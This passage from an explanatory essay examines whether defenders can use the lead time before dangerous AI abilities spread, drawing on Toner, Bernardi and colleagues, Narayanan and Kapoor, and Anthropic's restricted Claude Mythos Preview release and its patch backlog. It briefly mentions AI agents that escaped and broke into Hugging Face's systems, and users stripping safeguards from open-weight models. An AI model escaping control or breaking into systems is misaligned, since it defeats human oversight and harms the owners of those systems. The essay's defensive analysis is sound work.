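The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the adversary if neither has a deadline. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the deadline. If μ = 2 (an average of six months to deploy), λS = 0.95 and the head start lasts half a year, the factors are 68 and 77 per cent, and P is about 52 per cent. These values are also assumptions. Commey's baseline assumes faster defenders (μ = 2.5), which raises P to about 60 per cent.

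| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | 3-month head start | 6-month head start | 12-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 months | 35% | 52% | 64% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 26% | 32% | 33% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% |

A longer head start barely helps against adversaries who find substitutes quickly. Faster deployment helps in every row, so a developer that gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, gains more if it also helps them install their fixes. Under the first row's assumptions, the two weeks Z.ai gave its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3 would be enough only about 7 per cent of the time.

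Nobody has measured these rates. The lag between open and closed models is an imperfect guide, because a sophisticated adversary may steal a model sooner or need months to start using a published one. If the average wait for a substitute were six months, close to the measured lags, P in the worked example would fall from 52 to 43 per cent.

Commey's formulas also treat the groups' waiting times as independent, which rules out an event that gives everyone access at once, such as another company publishing an equally capable model. The developer in Commey's analysis has already trained the dangerous system, so the results apply to releasing a model and don't justify building one. The routes behind λS include theft and distillation, which adversaries couldn't use on a model the developer had never trained.

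## Can society protect itself if some developers are careless?

If some developers are careless and nobody can stop them, dangerous abilities will reach people who want to misuse them, and everyone's safety will depend on how hard it is to do harm with those abilities. Updated software, backups, vaccines and stocks of masks work whether or not the developer of the attacker's model was careful, but only if somebody puts them in place in time.

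### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time available for this the adaptation buffer. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a frontier model that its developer controls, and later in models that anyone can run. In between, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests using the time to help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, to build frontier AI into widely used security software, and to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not a security expert and offers these only as examples.

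Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited delay, in which developers keep new frontier models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. She supports this delay but does not support trying to keep an ability out of most hands indefinitely, because a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier. If trials show that each new model helps novices a little more with making a pathogen, defenders can start work before a really dangerous model exists.

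Delay and forecasting add up. Let D be the time defenders need, F how far ahead they see the ability coming, L the lag that would exist anyway, and d any deliberate delay. Defenders finish in time if

D ≤ F + L + d

If the work takes 12 months, the lag is five months and developers add two more, the forecast has to come at least five months before the ability does. Defenders also have to believe the forecast enough to spend money on the work.

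Toner doesn't claim that the strategy will always work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Somebody might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no lag, because attackers would already have the weights.

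She also excludes loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### Where defenders can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It divides the path to harm into five stages. Measures at the first two stages change which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation covers the other three, where the measures are avoidance, defence and remedy.

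Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular person.

| Stage | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model that writes convincing messages | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | Selling access only through monitored servers, and banning abusers |
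| Use | The criminal automates personalised emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: hiding staff names and contact details, and making punishment likely |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal reaches secret documents | Defence: staff training, automatic warnings, and a second person's approval for access to sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the documents to a state, which copies the weapon | Remedy: planting false documents among the real ones, and discouraging skilled staff from working for that state |

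A careless developer removes the protections in the first two rows and leaves the other three intact. If each of those three independently stopped half of the attempts that reached it, one attempt in eight would still do its full damage. That would greatly reduce the harm from ordinary crime, but it would be poor protection against an attack that needs to succeed only once, because attackers can keep trying.

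Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. In Britain, collisions between cars and pedestrians rose and later fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. But people learned from many separate deaths how to make roads safer. If the sufficiency premise is true, the first disaster may be too large to learn from, so societies would have to adapt before it happens.

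### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose resilience instead of nonproliferation, which they think would be too burdensome to enforce. They adopt a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and they include action taken in advance to limit the damage.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because a model rarely has enough context to tell whether a task is harmful. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and limits on access can stop a phishing attack whichever model wrote the message, so they keep working after a model's weights leak.

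Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be like: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and preparing specific defences such as early warning systems. The fourth includes open model releases and competition between developers. They admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but cautiously recommend them for now. Someone who fears loss of control could therefore accept the first three groups and reject the fourth.

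They also think the same defences would help against a misaligned system, a risk they consider speculative. This seems right for weak systems. Fewer flaws in Hugging Face's software would have made it harder for OpenAI's escaped agents to break in. It is much less clear that these defences would help against a system that can find new flaws faster than people fix the old ones, the kind of case Toner leaves out.

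Kapoor and Narayanan draw their historical evidence from computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download fuzzers, and defenders, who had advantages such as better access to the systems they were testing, ended up using them to good effect. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could knock major websites offline. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

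### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far of whether defenders use a buffer. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026, saying it could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to defend their own and open-source software by scanning it for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

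Some partners had already had the model for several weeks. On the day, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, gave his view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

#### How long did the head start last?

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated network attacks, but another model did the same almost immediately. The table shows the time since Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April.

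| What others had | Time after the announcement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which UK AISI ranked with Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking it had measured | Under 1 month |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, with open weights, which completed the longer simulated attack in one of ten attempts | Under 4 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with open weights, which its maker had trained to find software flaws | Nearly 5 months |

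The first row matters less for misuse than the others because GPT-5.5 is a closed model. For open-weight models, the buffer lasted roughly four to five months if coming close counts as catching up. It lasted longer for the hardest skills, such as taking full control of a machine through Chrome, which K3 never managed.

Anthropic made a similar forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), expecting many other developers to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

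Some researchers doubted that Mythos Preview had much of a lead. Soon after the announcement, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, if they were given the relevant piece of code. Critics replied that finding the relevant piece is most of the work, and that Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. They added that a model that calls every suspicious passage a flaw will also flag the real ones. The critics' point is strong, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that less capable models can find some flaws. Anthropic itself says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and can't exploit them as well as Mythos Preview can.

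Other people do keep finding the same flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. Defenders had no head start on flaws like these.

#### What defenders did with it

Companies that control their own code did well. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Microsoft has shipped over 5,100 security fixes in 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, though it also uses other AI tools.

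Open-source software, which much of the internet runs on and volunteers often maintain, fared worse. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, according to the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629. Between those dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while about 150 new reports arrived. At that patching rate, clearing the existing backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

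The backlog isn't as bad as this sounds, because many reports concern minor flaws or none. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers with no independent check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 such reports weren't security flaws and rated six others as minor. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and maintainers 51.3 per cent. But dealing with false alarms also takes maintainers' time, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

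VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, calls the project's results damning. It counts only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, and says the number rose by just 15 between September and November. The dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months, so the ledger seems to be out of date. By either count, Anthropic finds flaws much faster than anyone fixes them.

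#### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects a server only once it's installed. In one case, Claude helped an Anthropic researcher show that an attacker could take over certain Linux servers without logging in. Linux's developers released a fix in mid-October, but according to Hackaday, it still hadn't reached users of Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most common versions of Linux, on 31 October. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers reachable through the feature involved, and saw somebody apparently scanning the internet for them.

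A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one group of attackers whose AI turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. GLM-5.3 did the same with Firefox's fixes. So people had to install every fix that came out of Project Glasswing before attackers could turn it into an attack.

There has been no wave of attacks using these flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used two. Across all software, about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 are on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. A defender who quickly fixes the few hundred flaws that attackers use is therefore much safer than the size of the backlog suggests. However, these numbers reflect what attackers could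 do with recent tools, and the cost of developing attacks is falling. In October an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working attacks on a standard Linux system for about $1,279 each, all of which turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

Defenders therefore used the buffer unevenly. Large software companies fixed a great deal, while volunteers fell behind. Organisations that only use software depended on both. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. In October it opened a programme, with three levels of access, that security professionals can apply to. By then the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month.

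### Software and biology

Hacking may be the easiest threat for society to defend against. In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argued in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for defenders against Mythos Preview. The Linux case suggests that this was optimistic for software that passes through several organizations before it reaches users. But a patch costs almost nothing to copy, and a company can test and distribute it in days when it has to.

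Biological defence needs factories, trials and people's cooperation. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast and built on years of earlier research. Billions of people then waited much longer for a dose. Even at the speed of the Covid-19 vaccine, a five-month buffer would be too short to develop and approve a vaccine, and defenders can't design one for an engineered virus before they know what the virus is.

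Deliberate delay could add some months, but the rest of the time needed has to come from starting early on measures that work against many pathogens at once. Toner's list includes a universal flu vaccine, drugs that act on many viruses, factories that can switch production quickly, stocks of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. All of these take years to build, so governments have to pay for them before they know whether a disease is coming, or which one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that even a great effort would leave gaps, since perfect resilience to pathogens is nearly impossible.

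The buffer for some biological abilities has also been running for a while. Toner wrote in 2025 that it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Open-weight models' high scores on the laboratory tasks of *ABC-Bench* suggest that defenders in biology have less time left than they need, because their work is slow, though the scores don't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help.

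Attackers face physical obstacles in biology that they don't face in hacking. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on those obstacles. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. This is what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, and it works whichever model the attacker used. It has the same weakness as relying on AI developers to be careful, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. But DNA suppliers sell a physical product from a known address, so a government can license and inspect them far more easily than it can police people who download a model.

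#### Why governments put it off

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it needs many institutions to act together. A legislature must fund it, agencies must share information, and hospitals and local governments must change how they work. Restricting a few AI companies, by contrast, takes one order from the executive and puts the cost on the companies that create the risk.

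The American response to Mythos fits this account. Officials showed interest in stricter control in April, after companies with early access warned them about critical infrastructure. In early June the White House chose a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a government without prepared defences will have to choose between a crackdown and acceptance when the next such model arrives. They want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models now, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards.
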